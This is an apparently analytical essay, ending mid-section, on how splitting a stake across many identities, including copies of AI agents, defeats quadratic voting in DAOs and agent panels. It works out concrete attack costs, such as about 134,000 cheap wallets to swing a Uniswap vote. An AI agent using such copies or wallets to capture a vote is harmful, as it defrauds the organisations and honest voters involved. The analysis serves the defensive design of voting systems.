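# Can copies of an AI agent capture a vote? Quadratic voting and the cost of an extra identity

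## Quadratic voting, multiple identities and votes among AI agents

In quadratic voting, each voter has a budget of credits to spend on votes. Casting V votes on an issue costs V² credits, so w credits spent on one issue buy √w votes. The method is meant to let a few people who care a great deal outvote a larger number who hardly care, while preventing anyone with a big budget from buying the result. A known weakness is that a voter who can pose as several people gets more votes from the same credits.

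AI agents are programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks with little supervision. Some now vote on answers or rate one another, and some can hold the tokens that carry voting rights in online organisations. Running a copy of an agent takes very little effort, so it matters whether votes among agents are also vulnerable to multiple identities, and under which rules.

### Why the price is quadratic

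| Votes on one issue | Total cost in credits | Cost of the last vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 199 |

The design relies on the marginal cost in the last column, which is roughly twice the number of votes the voter already has. A sensible voter keeps buying votes until the next one costs more than it is worth to her. Its worth depends on how much she cares about the result and on the chance that one vote will decide it. Someone who cares three times as much therefore buys three times as many votes.

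Lalley and Weyl (2018) model this in *Quadratic Voting*. Let 2u be the value to a voter, in credits, of option A winning instead of option B (negative if she prefers B), and let p be her estimate of the chance that one more vote would be decisive. She chooses her number of votes v to maximise 2puv − v², her expected gain minus the credits she spends. Setting the derivative to zero gives v = pu. If every voter has the same p, the sum of all votes is p times the sum of all the u's, so the two sums have the same sign. A therefore wins exactly when its supporters stand to gain more in total than its opponents stand to lose.

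With p = 0.5, two voters who mildly prefer B (u = −2 each) buy one vote each against A, and one voter who strongly prefers A (u = 6) buys three votes for it. A wins by one vote, whereas an ordinary majority vote would have chosen B.

Lalley and Weyl prove that a pricing rule picks the option with the greater total value, for every possible set of voters and every p, if and only if it is quadratic. Suppose v votes cost v^a, so that a = 2 is the quadratic rule. As a approaches 1, a voter who cares only slightly more than the others buys vastly more votes, and the voter who cares most decides the outcome. As a grows very large, everybody buys one vote and the system becomes ordinary majority rule.

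The theorem assumes that voters agree on p. It also assumes that credits are distributed in a way the society accepts as fair, such as in equal shares, because the sum of the u's measures welfare only if a credit is worth about the same to everyone. Finally, there must be enough other issues coming up to make unspent credits worth keeping.

The agreement on p is an idealisation. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) shows that strategic voters will not all face the same chance of being decisive. *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015) describes the problem this creates: when most of the value lies on one side, a rare extremist on the other side may find it worthwhile to buy as many votes as everyone else combined. The chance that such a person exists shrinks as the population grows, so the efficiency result holds in the limit of a large electorate.

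The algebra also assumes that each voter appears only once. The square applies to everything one person buys, so the system must know which purchases are hers. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026) make this explicit in *Concave is the New Linear*, calling a "single, verified, and stable identity" the premise of the optimality theorem. They also credit Lalley and Weyl with a warning about high-stakes uses that lack central identity checks. That seems generous, because the 2018 article advises against high-stakes political and corporate uses before smaller trials but does not mention identity.

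### Equal credits and token balances

Two rather different schemes are called quadratic voting. In the first, which *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) analyses, an organiser gives every voter the same number of credits to spread over several issues. A voter who spends heavily on one issue has less left for the others, and this sacrifice reveals how much she cares.

The second comes from blockchain organisations. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its rules and treasury in programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single company runs. Its members vote with tradable tokens. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025), in *Slaying the Dragon*, say the most common arrangement is a yes-or-no ballot with one vote per token. This gives control to the largest holders, and designers have repeatedly proposed counting the square root of each balance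 instead. A holder of 10,000 tokens would then have 100 votes, while a hundred holders of 100 tokens each would have 1,000 votes between them.

This second scheme uses the same formula, but the theorem does not seem to apply to it. A snapshot records each wallet's balance before the vote, and the holder keeps her tokens afterwards. She therefore has no reason to cast fewer votes on issues she cares little about, so the number of votes cast reflects her wealth and hardly reflects how strongly she feels. A token distribution that arose from early investment and trading is also not a fair division of credits in Lalley and Weyl's sense. The scheme still gives large holdings less than proportional weight, which may be worthwhile in itself, but a holder can undo this by splitting her tokens among extra names.

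### One party under many names

A party with 100 credits and one name gets 10 votes. If it can register 25 names and put 4 credits behind each, every name casts 2 votes and the party gets 50, although neither its stake nor the strength of its preference has changed. Bennett and colleagues prove that charging a fee for each wallet does not restore the discount applied to large holders' votes. Where an organiser gives every name equal credits, the party doesn't need to divide its budget, because each new name receives its own full set of credits.

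Computer scientists call the forging of several identities by one entity a Sybil attack. The term dates from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which distinguished entities from identities. An entity is an actual participant in a network, and an identity is the lasting label by which other participants know it, in the simplest case a string computed from a cryptographic key. Douceur was thinking of peer-to-peer systems that store a file on several machines for safety, which doesn't help if those machines are really one machine. In voting, an identity is whatever the system counts as one voter, such as a wallet, an account, a registered agent or a verified person.

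He concluded that without a central authority to confirm that each identity belongs to a different entity, the attack is always possible except under assumptions that no large system meets. He considered making every identity prove that it has its own resources, for instance by solving a computational puzzle within a time limit. But an entity with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can still pass as ρ participants.

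Weyl had looked at the same problem for quadratic voting among people and was not very worried about it. He imagined the most extreme voter in an electorate the size of California's registering under several names. By his estimate, one or two dozen false names could do real damage if nobody expected them. If other voters did expect the fraud, they would buy more votes in response, and the cheat would need hundreds of thousands of names. He thought the authorities would probably notice even the smaller fraud because it required large purchases. Weyl stresses that these are heuristic approximations. His reassurance also depends on an authority that watches the purchases and can work out who is behind them, which a public blockchain doesn't have.

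### What it means to copy an agent

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn one piece of text into another. An agent consists of a model, a set of instructions, and a program that lets the model use tools such as a search engine or a wallet. To copy an agent, the operator starts another run with the same weights and instructions, and does not have to train anything. An operator who rents the model from a provider can do this without having the weights, by sending a second request.

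Copies do not share thoughts while they run unless the operator connects them. They do not always agree, because models normally choose their words partly at random, and an operator can turn this randomness up or down. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), 28 models voted four times on each item, once with the randomness switched off and three times with it on. Each model's four votes on an item used the same prompt, so they closely resemble votes cast by copies of one agent.

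Many experiments use agents that are copies only in a looser sense. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), three representatives vote on a plan. Every action is a separate call to the same model, but each representative is instructed to maximise the payoff of its own constituency. Because they share weights but have different instructions, one would expect them to vote against each other when their constituencies' interests conflict.

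The number of copies of an agent can differ from the number of identities it votes with. For example, a single run of an agent could hold the keys to 25 wallets and vote from all of them, while a thousand copies working behind one account would have one vote. Copying an agent changes the result of a vote only if the system registers the copy as a separate voter, either by design or by mistake.

### Where agents vote now

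*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) lists several possible roles for language models in a vote: taking part in a collective decision, simulating or advising human voters, combining the preferences of several models, and choosing among outputs that other systems produced. The best established is the panel, in which several models or several runs of one model answer a question and a vote settles the final answer. Simple majority is the usual rule. *EMS* (2026) refines it by consulting the agents one after another and stopping early to save computation. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, Kaesberg (2024) built MALLM, a framework that gives different personas to agents running on the same model and compares voting with consensus and with a single judge. One of the ballots in *MALLM* (2025) asks each agent to distribute 10 points among the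 proposed solutions. Quadratic voting would instead count the square root of the points each agent gives to each solution.

Some panels of AI models already use quadratic voting. In *Mixture-of-Models* (Pecerskis and Smirnovs, 2026), three different models each propose an answer and then score the other two proposals from a budget of 100 points. The program deletes any points a model gives itself, scales down overspending, and takes the square root of each share. A judge that puts its whole budget behind one proposal gives it a score of 1, while a judge that splits the budget evenly gives each about 0.71. The proposal with the highest average leads the round. Over several rounds, a trio of small models went from 53.9% to 80.0% on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, though that gain comes from the whole procedure, not the square root alone.

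A Sybil attack makes little sense in this experiment, since the people running it chose the three models and would only be cheating themselves. But Pecerskis and Smirnovs also envisage panels of models hosted by independent operators. The ban on voting for oneself would be a weak protection on those panels because it applies to each seat separately. Two copies of one model in two seats could each score the other's proposal.

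In DAOs, quadratic voting is still mostly a proposal, and as far as the evidence shows, voting by agents is too. Agents are technically able to vote, because a wallet is a cryptographic key and software can hold a key as well as a person can. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 academic papers on agents and blockchains and found that isolated works had begun to explore a role for AI in governance, but found no unified treatment of the security problems this raises. The infrastructure for such votes is still being developed. ERC-8436, a draft standard from October 2026, sets out how groups of agents, people or contracts could record ballots and results on the Ethereum blockchain (EconoTimes, *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards*, 2026). An earlier draft, *ERC-8033* (Parikh and Ross, 2025), describes councils of agents that answer questions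 for other programs.

Registries in which agents receive ratings have developed much further. The largest experiment follows ERC-8004, whose contracts have been live since January 2026, although *AgentValve* (2026) still describes it as a proposed standard. An agent that registers receives a transferable token as its identity. Clients, which may also be agents, then post numerical scores for it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings on three blockchains by mid-May. But only 3% to 15% of the registrations, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description file with at least one service address, so most of these identities have no working agent behind them.

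Rating differs from quadratic voting because raters have no budget of credits to spread. Extra identities are a problem for both, and in rating the problem is no longer hypothetical. The contract rejects ratings from an agent's own owner and operators, but it only compares addresses, so they can get past the check with a second wallet. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59.2% and 90.6% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as showing coordinated Sybil behaviour. A future registry could give each rater credits and count the square root of the credits spent, but it would also need a way to tell raters apart, which the present one lacks.

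Shareholder voting is the most conventional of these settings, but using AI representatives in it is so far only a proposal. Mutual funds usually vote the shares they hold on their investors' behalf, and few investors use the chance to influence those votes. In a pilot by the fund manager Vanguard, 2% of eligible investors did so. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every investor an AI representative that learns her preferences and estimates how likely she would be to support each proposal. The fund would add up these estimates, weighting each by the investor's share of the money in the fund. An investor who split her money across 25 accounts, with 25 representatives, would therefore have the same influence as with one. Splitting would increase her influence only if the fund weighted each account by the square root of the money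 in it.

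## Why splitting a stake restores linear voting power

A party with 100 credits gets 10 votes under one name and 50 under 25 names. More generally, a holder who divides w tokens equally among n identities casts √(w/n) votes from each, for a total of n × √(w/n) = √(nw) votes. This is √n times what she would get from one identity, so four identities double her votes and a hundred multiply them by ten.

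Nothing in this formula limits n. With a million identities, 100 tokens give 10,000 votes, as many as an honest holder would get from 100 million tokens. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge in a plain-language account of their paper that if splitting is free, the best strategy yields infinitely many votes. The party that creates the most identities then wins, almost regardless of the size of its stake.

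Splitting a stake makes votes proportional to tokens only when each extra identity costs something. On a blockchain it normally does, because the network charges a fee for every transaction. If identities are free, votes no longer depend on tokens in any regular way, so splitting does not, strictly speaking, restore linear voting power.

### A cost for each identity

Bennett and colleagues build these fees into a model. Let a now be the number of tokens a holder controls. She pays a shared cost p once, for example to set up a program that sends out the transfers, and a per-identity cost c for each wallet, which covers moving tokens into it and casting its vote. All costs are in tokens, so a holder with n identities has a − p − nc tokens left to vote with.

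She does best to divide these tokens equally, because each extra token adds less to a large balance than to a small one. Two wallets with 90 and 10 tokens cast 9.5 + 3.2 = 12.7 votes, while two wallets with 50 tokens each cast 14.1. The general reason is Jensen's inequality. For a concave function such as the square root, the average of the function's values is never higher than its value at the average:

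(√w₁ + √w₂ + … + √wₙ) / n ≤ √((w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n)

The two sides are equal when all the balances are equal, so no division of the same tokens among n wallets gives more voting power than an even split.

It remains to find the best n. Write A for a − p. Each identity costs A/n in all and holds A/n − c after fees, so the total number of votes is

V = n√(A/n − c) = √(n(A − nc)).

More identities raise the first factor under the root and lower the second. The product is zero when n = 0 and again when n = A/c, where fees use up the whole budget. It is a parabola in n, so it peaks halfway between these points, at n = A/(2c). Each identity then holds 2c − c = c tokens and casts √c votes, and the total is

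V = A/(2c) × √c = (a − p) / (2√c).

The best balance per identity equals the cost of the identity, however rich the holder is. A holder with twice the budget therefore creates twice as many identities, each with the same balance, and gets twice the votes. The square root still applies to each identity's balance, but her total votes grow in proportion to her budget.

The table shows the best split of 10,000 tokens when there is no shared cost.

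| Cost per identity (tokens) | Number of identities | Tokens in each | Votes from each | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 10 | 500 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 500,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 50,000 |

With a single identity, she would have about 100 votes in every row. If her stake doubled to 20,000 tokens, each total in the last column would double, but her votes with a single identity would rise only to 141.

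The shared cost p does little to prevent this, because it is subtracted from the budget once and leaves the votes per remaining token unchanged. At a per-identity cost of 1 token, p would have to reach 9,800 of the 10,000 tokens before the best split gave no more votes than a single identity.

### How small a stake is worth splitting

Even a small holder can gain votes by splitting. If a holder has a tokens and each identity costs c, with no shared cost, one identity casts √(a − c) votes and two cast √(2(a − 2c)) in total. Two identities therefore cast more votes when a is greater than 3c. For example, if an identity costs 1 token, a holder of 4 tokens gets 1.73 votes with one identity and 2 votes with two, each of which has 1 token left after its fee. In general, moving from n identities to n + 1 adds votes whenever a is greater than (2n + 1)c.

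The best split is expensive because half of the budget goes on fees. Bennett and colleagues use this cost to explain why honest holders usually won't split their tokens. An honest holder would be paying heavily for extra influence, whereas an attacker may not care what happens to her money as long as she wins.

That is true at the optimum, but most holders would not need to create so many identities. With 10,000 tokens and a cost of 1 token per identity, a hundred identities use up only 1% of the stake and raise the total from 100 votes to 995. If a large holder doesn't split her stake, the fee is probably not the reason. Bennett and colleagues also cite Kaplow and Kominers's argument that social and psychological motives, more than calculation, would determine how many votes people cast under quadratic voting. Such motives seem a better explanation for not splitting, although they may not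 apply to a fund or a company that votes by calculation.

If every holder split their stake optimally, votes would be proportional to tokens, as under one token, one vote, but everyone would have wasted half their stake on fees. But if only a dishonest holder splits, her votes grow in proportion to her tokens, while the square root still reduces the votes of the large honest holders who might have stopped her. She then needs far fewer tokens to win than she would under one token, one vote.

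### Why the cost must be above zero

At a given cost per identity, c, votes grow linearly with the stake, and each token buys 1/(2√c) votes. That number rises as identities get cheaper, though more slowly than the cost falls. Cutting c to a hundredth multiplies the votes by ten. The three rows of the table are therefore straight lines with very different slopes.

If an extra identity cost nothing (c = 0), voting power would not be linear in stake. The best balance per identity would be zero and the best number of identities infinite, so any stake, however small, could outvote any other. Bennett and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that a wallet has a transfer fee, a voting fee or a minimum balance above zero. A small positive cost gives an attacker a finite but very large number of votes, in proportion to her tokens.

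The result is "near-linear" rather than exactly linear because the number of identities has to be a whole number. For a holder with 5 tokens and a cost of 1 per identity, the formula gives 2.5 votes, but reaching that would take two and a half identities. With either two or three, she gets about 2.45 votes. With thousands of tokens, the rounding makes no visible difference.

Designers have hoped that blockchain fees, which change from day to day, would deter holders from splitting their stakes. Jump Crypto's *Square Root Voting* (2022), a trading firm's case for the square-root rule, suggested that the rule might work better for a while on networks with high fees, but predicted that this defence would fail in the long run as fees came down. The formula supports that prediction and shows that even high fees are a weak defence. At a cost of 100 tokens per identity, the holder in the table still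 gets five times as many votes by splitting as by using a single identity.

### Other voting rules

One might hope that a different curve would do better than the square root. Bennett and colleagues prove that no concave curve does, as long as it is finite, increasing and positive. Suppose a wallet with x tokens casts f(x) votes. Including its cost, the wallet takes x + c tokens from the budget, so every token spent on it yields

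g(x) = f(x) / (x + c)

votes. Let κ (the Greek letter kappa) be the highest value of g that any permitted balance can reach. No token can then yield more than κ votes, and the total can never exceed κ(a − p). A holder with a large budget can get as close to that ceiling as she likes by filling wallet after wallet with the balance at which g is highest. The ratio of her votes to a − p therefore approaches κ as her budget grows.

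The best balance per wallet satisfies f′(x) = f(x)/(x + c), where f′ is the slope of the curve. At that balance, adding one more token to a wallet produces as many votes as the average token, counting tokens spent on fees. If it would produce more, the wallets are too small, and if it would produce fewer, the holder gains votes by opening another wallet.

For a power rule f(x) = x^β, with β between 0 and 1, this condition gives a best balance of βc/(1 − β) and

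κ = β^β (1 − β)^(1−β) / c^(1−β).

Setting β = ½ recovers the square-root result. Under the logarithmic rule f(x) = ln(x + 1), κ is W((c − 1)/e)/(c − 1), where W is the Lambert function and W(z) is the number y that solves y·e^y = z. As c approaches 1, κ approaches 1/e, or about 0.37.

The next table compares the formulas numerically, again using 10,000 tokens and no shared cost, with a cost of 1 token per identity.

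| Rule | Votes from one identity | Best balance per identity | Votes from the best split | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 100 | 1.00 | 5,000 | 50 times |
| Fourth root (β = 0.25) | 10 | 0.33 | 5,699 | 570 times |
| Logarithm | 9.2 | 1.72 | 3,679 | 399 times |

The fourth root and the logarithm reduce the voting power of large balances much more than the square root does, and splitting a balance gains far more votes under them. A designer who chooses a steeper discount to counter the concentration of tokens therefore makes the rule easier to exploit.

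Bennett and colleagues also prove a weaker result for every rule that depends only on a wallet's balance, concave or not. Such a rule must give some balance k a positive number of votes, f(k), or nobody could vote. A holder can fill as many wallets as possible with k tokens each and get f(k) votes from each, so her total grows at least in proportion to her budget. For example, if a rule gives one vote to any wallet with at least 100 tokens and never more than one, a holder of 10,000 tokens who pays 1 token per wallet can fill 99 wallets and cast 99 votes.

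Mohan, Khezr and Berg (2024) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Voting with Time Commitment for Decentralized Governance*. They show that an organisation which weights votes by tokens alone cannot resist both false identities and rule by the wealthy. When identities are free, a rule resists splitting only if a balance of x + y tokens gets at least as many votes as separate balances of x and y would get together. Repeating this step shows that ten times the tokens must bring at least ten times the votes, which is the advantage that the quadratic rule was supposed to reduce.

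Splitting a stake still restores linear voting power when ballots are secret. QV-net, a recent system for quadratic voting, hides how people vote but still takes the square root separately for each wallet. Bennett and colleagues point out that their theorem therefore applies to it unchanged.

### Minimum balances

A minimum voting balance of m tokens limits how many wallets a holder can split her tokens among. If m is no greater than c, the minimum has no effect under the square-root rule, because the best wallet already holds c tokens. If m is greater than c, the best wallet holds exactly m tokens, and each token in the budget yields √m/(m + c) votes.

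With 10,000 tokens and a cost of 1 token per identity, a minimum of 100 tokens cuts the best total from 5,000 votes to 990. That is still about ten times what a single identity would get, and it still doubles when the stake doubles.

The minimum also excludes everybody who holds fewer than 100 tokens. Jump Crypto objected in 2022 that a minimum stake hinders false identities in general but does harm in a vote, because small holders cannot vote at all. Quadratic voting was meant to help these people. A higher minimum would exclude more of them, and to prevent an attacker from gaining by a split, it would have to be about half of her stake or more, so that she could not fill two wallets.

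### A replay of 50 votes

The algebra shows that a splitter's votes grow with her stake, but it doesn't show whether she could afford to win a real election. To estimate whether she could, Bennett and colleagues took the ten most recent completed proposals, as of April 2026, from each of five blockchain organisations. Three of them run services on Ethereum: ENS runs a naming system for blockchain addresses, Compound a lending service and Uniswap a token exchange. The other two, Arbitrum and ZKsync, are rollups, cheaper networks that process transactions themselves and post records of them to Ethereum.

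For each proposal, the researchers recounted the votes under several rules, using the voting weight of every address that had voted. They then calculated the smallest budget an attacker would need to match the combined votes of these addresses. This overstates the budget she would need, because they counted every voter as her opponent, including any who had voted for the side she might favour.

Blockchains measure a transaction's work in units of gas, and users pay a price per unit that varies with demand. The researchers assumed that on Ethereum, transferring tokens to a wallet takes 65,000 units, and assigning the wallet's voting power and casting its vote takes 175,000. For the two rollups, where users also pay for posting data to Ethereum, they assumed 500,000 units for splitting and voting. They used gas and token prices from around the day of each proposal and set the shared cost to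 zero.

The table gives the average budget for each organisation. The "discount" is how many times cheaper the attack becomes when the organisation switches from one token, one vote to the square-root rule.

| Organisation | One token, one vote | Square root | Discount | Logarithm | Fourth root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | 1,472 | $3,300 | $149 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | 1,820 | $2,400 | $97 |
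| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | 1,172 | $1,700 | $1,800 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | 3,006 | $4,300 | $970 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | 4,039 | $4,900 | $1,300 |

Under one token, one vote, splitting a stake gains an attacker nothing, so they have to match the honest voters' stake. On Uniswap, that would cost about $303 million, compared with about $75,000 under the square-root rule and little more than the price of a laptop under the fourth-root rule.

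The Uniswap discount of 4,039 combines two effects. The square root shrinks the votes of large honest holders, and splitting lets the attacker avoid the same reduction. To separate these effects, Bennett and colleagues calculated that the same $74,900 in a single wallet would yield about 1/259 of the votes needed, or 0.38%. The other 99.62% comes from splitting alone.

Votes from a single wallet grow with the square root of its balance, so an attacker restricted to one wallet would need roughly 259² ≈ 67,000 times as much money. That is about $5 billion, or some 17 times the cost under one token, one vote. Quadratic voting would therefore do what its supporters want on Uniswap if every holder had one wallet, but the opposite if an attacker could have any number of them.

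The same ratio also determines the number of wallets. At the best split, the gain over a single wallet is half the square root of a/c, and the number of wallets is a/(2c). A gain of 259 therefore implies about 134,000 wallets, each holding roughly 28 cents' worth of tokens and costing another 28 cents in fees. These figures are approximate because they come from averages over ten proposals, but they suggest that the attack would require a program, though a simple one would be enough.

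### How well the estimate holds up

The replay is a calculation, and nobody has yet carried out the attack on these organisations. Large-scale uses of quadratic rules on blockchains have mostly been to distribute grants, so there is little direct experience to check the calculation against.

Bennett and colleagues concede that they hold honest turnout fixed, although a visible attack might bring out more voters. They cite an average turnout of about 5% of all tokens in such organisations. The attacker's budget is 2√c times the votes she has to match, so it grows in proportion to them. Even a twentyfold increase in honest votes would raise the cost on Uniswap only from $75,000 to about $1.5 million, while the cost under one token, one vote would rise to $6 billion. Honest holders could not easily respond by splitting their own tokens, because the system usually records balances before voting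 opens.

The recorded weights come from elections under a different rule, which is a more serious difficulty that the paper does not discuss. Holders in ENS, Compound and Uniswap must assign their voting power to an address, either their own or a representative's. When many holders choose the same representative, the recount takes one square root of their combined tokens. In a real quadratic vote, these holders would have a strong reason to vote separately, or the system might take the square root of each holder's tokens before adding the results.

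Suppose 100 representatives each vote with a million tokens and an identity costs 0.04 tokens. The representatives have 100,000 votes in total, which an attacker can match with 40,000 tokens. If the same 100 million tokens were split evenly among 10,000 addresses, they would produce a million votes, and the attacker would need 400,000 tokens. Her discount would fall from 2,500 to 250. The published discounts may therefore be too high by a factor of roughly ten, but the attack would still be cheap after correcting for this.

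The example also shows that, relative to its cost under a one-token-one-vote rule, the attack is cheapest in organisations where a few addresses hold most of the honest weight. These organisations also have the strongest reason to want a quadratic rule.

The model assumes an attacker who wants as many votes as possible, regardless of whether winning is worth the price. Bennett and colleagues chose this as a worst case because the reward for an attack often lies outside the vote. They cite the attempt on Indexed Finance in November 2023, in which attackers bought voting tokens and proposed to take control of the organisation's funds. The members stopped them only by making their own treasury permanently inaccessible.

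For an attacker who wants a profit, the $75,000 and the $303 million are different kinds of expense. About half of the $75,000 goes on fees and is lost whatever the result, while she keeps the other half as tokens. Under one token, one vote, she keeps nearly all of the $303 million as tokens and can try to sell them afterwards. However, buying $303 million worth of tokens would push up their price, which the replay ignores, and few attackers could raise that much money.

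Winning the vote may also not be enough to seize a treasury. In many organisations, only holders with more than a set number of tokens can submit proposals, and wallets with 28 cents each would not qualify. The attacker would have to hold more tokens in one wallet, find a large holder to submit her proposal, or wait for a proposal that suits her. Some organisations also delay carrying out decisions to give members time to react. These obstacles raise the cost of seizing a treasury above the figures in the table, but they don't protect an ordinary vote on somebody else's proposal.

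Finally, the model assumes that fees are proportional to the number of identities, which is not quite true on a busy network. At 240,000 units of gas per wallet, 134,000 wallets would use 32 billion units, and buying that much gas quickly would drive up its price. The attacker can reduce this effect by preparing the wallets well in advance and spreading the votes over the several days that a ballot typically lasts. If she keeps the wallets for later proposals, she doesn't have to pay for the transfers again.

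An organisation could try to break the proportion by charging more for each further wallet that belongs to the same holder. If the charge rose fast enough, the theorem would no longer apply. But the organisation would have to know which wallets belong together, and if it knew that, it could simply take the square root of the holder's whole balance. Refundable deposits tie up the attacker's money without spending it, and they deter her only if somebody can rule that she has cheated and confiscate them, which usually also requires knowing who is behind the wallets. Bennett and colleagues therefore recommend combining concave rules with proof of personhood, a credential meant to be used once per person, or with a second chamber that counts tokens linearly.

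### What a split looks like from outside

An organisation that watches only account balances may mistake a split stake for a wider spread of power. Researchers often measure decentralisation by how tokens are spread across accounts. One such measure, min-entropy, is −log₂ of the largest account's share of all tokens, so a higher number indicates that power is more widely spread.

Suppose one holder has 5,000 of an organisation's 10,000 tokens, and 50 other people have 100 each. The largest share is one half, so the min-entropy is 1. If the large holder splits her tokens evenly among 50 wallets, the largest account has only 1% of the total and the min-entropy rises to 6.6, though she still owns half of the tokens. Under the square-root rule, ignoring fees, her votes increase from 71 to 500, as many as everyone else has combined.

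In *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose grouping accounts with matching interests before measuring the spread. They prove that a split leaves their measure unchanged, because all the holder's accounts fall into one group. In the example, it would stay at 1. An earlier treatment of the same measure, *DAO Decentralization* (2023), shows that for the usual kinds of entropy, counting accounts separately can make an organisation look more decentralised than grouping them does, but never less.

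The proof assumes that all of a holder's accounts have the same interests, and applying the measure requires knowing those interests. In practice, Fábrega and colleagues have to estimate them from records such as past votes. A new wallet has no past votes, and an attacker who expects the measure to be used could have her wallets vote differently on proposals that don't matter to her.

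## The view that copyable agents inherit the flaw in a worse form

The splitting argument applies equally whether a person or a program controls the wallets. Some researchers expect a worse problem when the voters are software, because an owner can copy software but not people.

Xia and colleagues make this case most directly. A proof-of-personhood scheme can use a person's body or network of acquaintances to check whether they have already registered. An agent has no body to check, and its operator can duplicate its capabilities at "near-zero marginal cost". They conclude that no current standard lets an organisation count AI voters as distinct entities.

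It is not even clear what the organisation should count. Xia and colleagues suggest defining an agent's uniqueness by its model, its operator and its declared capabilities. The model alone is not enough, because thousands of unrelated owners may rent the same one, and an operator can declare any capabilities she likes. Xia and colleagues formally require that two different agents never share an identifier, which a thousand copies with a thousand identifiers would satisfy. They say in the text that the harder half of the task is to stop one operator from passing off many agents as independent, but their formula doesn't express this.

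Johnson (2026) encounters the same difficulty in *Deliberative Curation*, which proposes a voting protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Agents with a good record get more weight, and every newcomer gets the same small minimum. One party with m new identities can therefore add at most m times that minimum to a vote. This limit is less reassuring for agents than it might be for people because, as Johnson points out, an attacker can use a program to create thousands of agents. If a newcomer has a hundredth of a trusted agent's weight, 5,001 newcomers outvote 50 trusted agents.

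Johnson's rules seem to offer some protection against this, because only reviewers can vote, and an attacker's agents, like all newcomers, would first have to do enough useful work to become reviewers. But Johnson also expects agents to earn trust much faster than human contributors, since taking part requires so little of them, and calls the waiting period a weak barrier to a patient attacker.

The best reason to think that the flaw gets worse with agents is probably that they can produce what used to take a person's time, such as a written argument or a record of useful contributions. Where a system asks voters for these, few people could keep supplying them under a thousand names, but an operator of agents only has to pay for more computation. Capturing a token vote from thousands of wallets takes only a simple program, so a language model would only add expense.

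Shulman and Bostrom raised this worry before today's agents existed. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), they imagine people who can duplicate themselves at will, and they expect that constitutions would change to keep elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". They were writing about digital minds that might have interests of their own, while the agents in this case vote on behalf of an owner, but in both cases extra copies add voting power.

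### From wallets to registered agents

Bennett and colleagues' model of token voting translates into a model of voting agents as follows.

| Token voting | Symbol | Voting by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet | – | Registered agent |
| Budget of tokens | a | Tokens or credits that the owner controls |
| Cost of setting up the attack | p | Writing the program that starts and registers the copies |
| Fee for moving tokens to a wallet | s | Registering one agent |
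| Fee for casting a wallet's vote | v | Computation for one agent's vote |
| Minimum balance | m | Deposit for each agent |

The per-identity cost c is again s + v. Registration is a one-off expense, so a copy's average cost per vote falls as it votes more often. If registering costs 4 cents and voting costs 1 cent, the first vote costs 5 cents, but ten votes cost 14 cents, or 1.4 cents each.

The translation is least exact for the voting fee. An operator who has already decided how her copies will vote can run the model once, or not at all, and send the same ballot from every identity. The computation then becomes part of the shared cost p, and c falls to the registration fee plus the cost of submitting a ballot. She has to pay for separate runs only if each voter must submit something different, such as an original argument.

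A deposit, like a minimum balance, remains the owner's money. If every agent must deposit $10, someone with a thousand copies ties up $10,000 but doesn't spend it. A minimum balance of tokens also gives its owner votes, though, which a deposit doesn't have to do.

### Where the copies get their credits

How much an owner gains by copying her agent depends on where the copies get their credits. If she divides a fixed budget of tokens among the copies and also uses those tokens to pay for creating them, the splitting theorem applies unchanged. Suppose she has 1,000 tokens worth $1 each, and a copy costs 5 cents. Her best plan is to create 10,000 copies, each voting with 5 cents' worth of tokens. Together they cast 2,236 votes, compared with about 32 from a single agent.

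An organiser might instead issue credits that nobody can buy, while owners pay for registration and computation in dollars. The fees then don't reduce an owner's credits, so every extra copy adds votes, and only her dollar budget limits how many she can run. With w credits and M dollars for fees at c dollars a copy, she can run M/c copies, which cast √(wM/c) votes between them. With 100 credits and $50 at 5 cents a copy, she can run 1,000 copies and cast about 316 votes.

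This is a milder version of the problem, because doubling her spending raises her votes by only 41%. It is milder still if the system accepts only whole votes, because the smallest vote then costs one credit and 100 credits can buy at most 100 votes, however many copies share them.

The problem is most serious when every new identity receives a fresh allowance of B credits. An owner who runs k copies, at a cost of c each, can cast k√B votes on one issue. She doesn't have to split a fixed budget among the copies, so each has as many credits as an honest agent. Her votes grow in direct proportion to what she spends on copies, and the square root affects only the number of votes per copy, √B.

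In *MALLM* and Mixture-of-Models, each agent gets a fresh allowance of this kind, as points to distribute, but the researchers choose the agents. If an open system adopted the same design, anyone could get another allowance by registering another agent.

Finally, the credits can belong to the owner, with all her agents drawing on one pool. Copying then gains her nothing, as long as the system adds up everything her agents spend on an issue before taking the square root. If it took the root for each agent separately, she could again gain votes by splitting a fixed budget among them.

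Shulman and Bostrom suggest a similar adjustment, in which people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with their copies. Under quadratic voting, they would need to share votes rather than credits, because splitting the same credits among several copies lets them cast more votes in total. Either way, someone has to know which voters are copies of each other.

The next table compares these arrangements for an owner who spends $50 on 1,000 copies and puts all her credits into one issue, in a system that accepts fractions of a vote.

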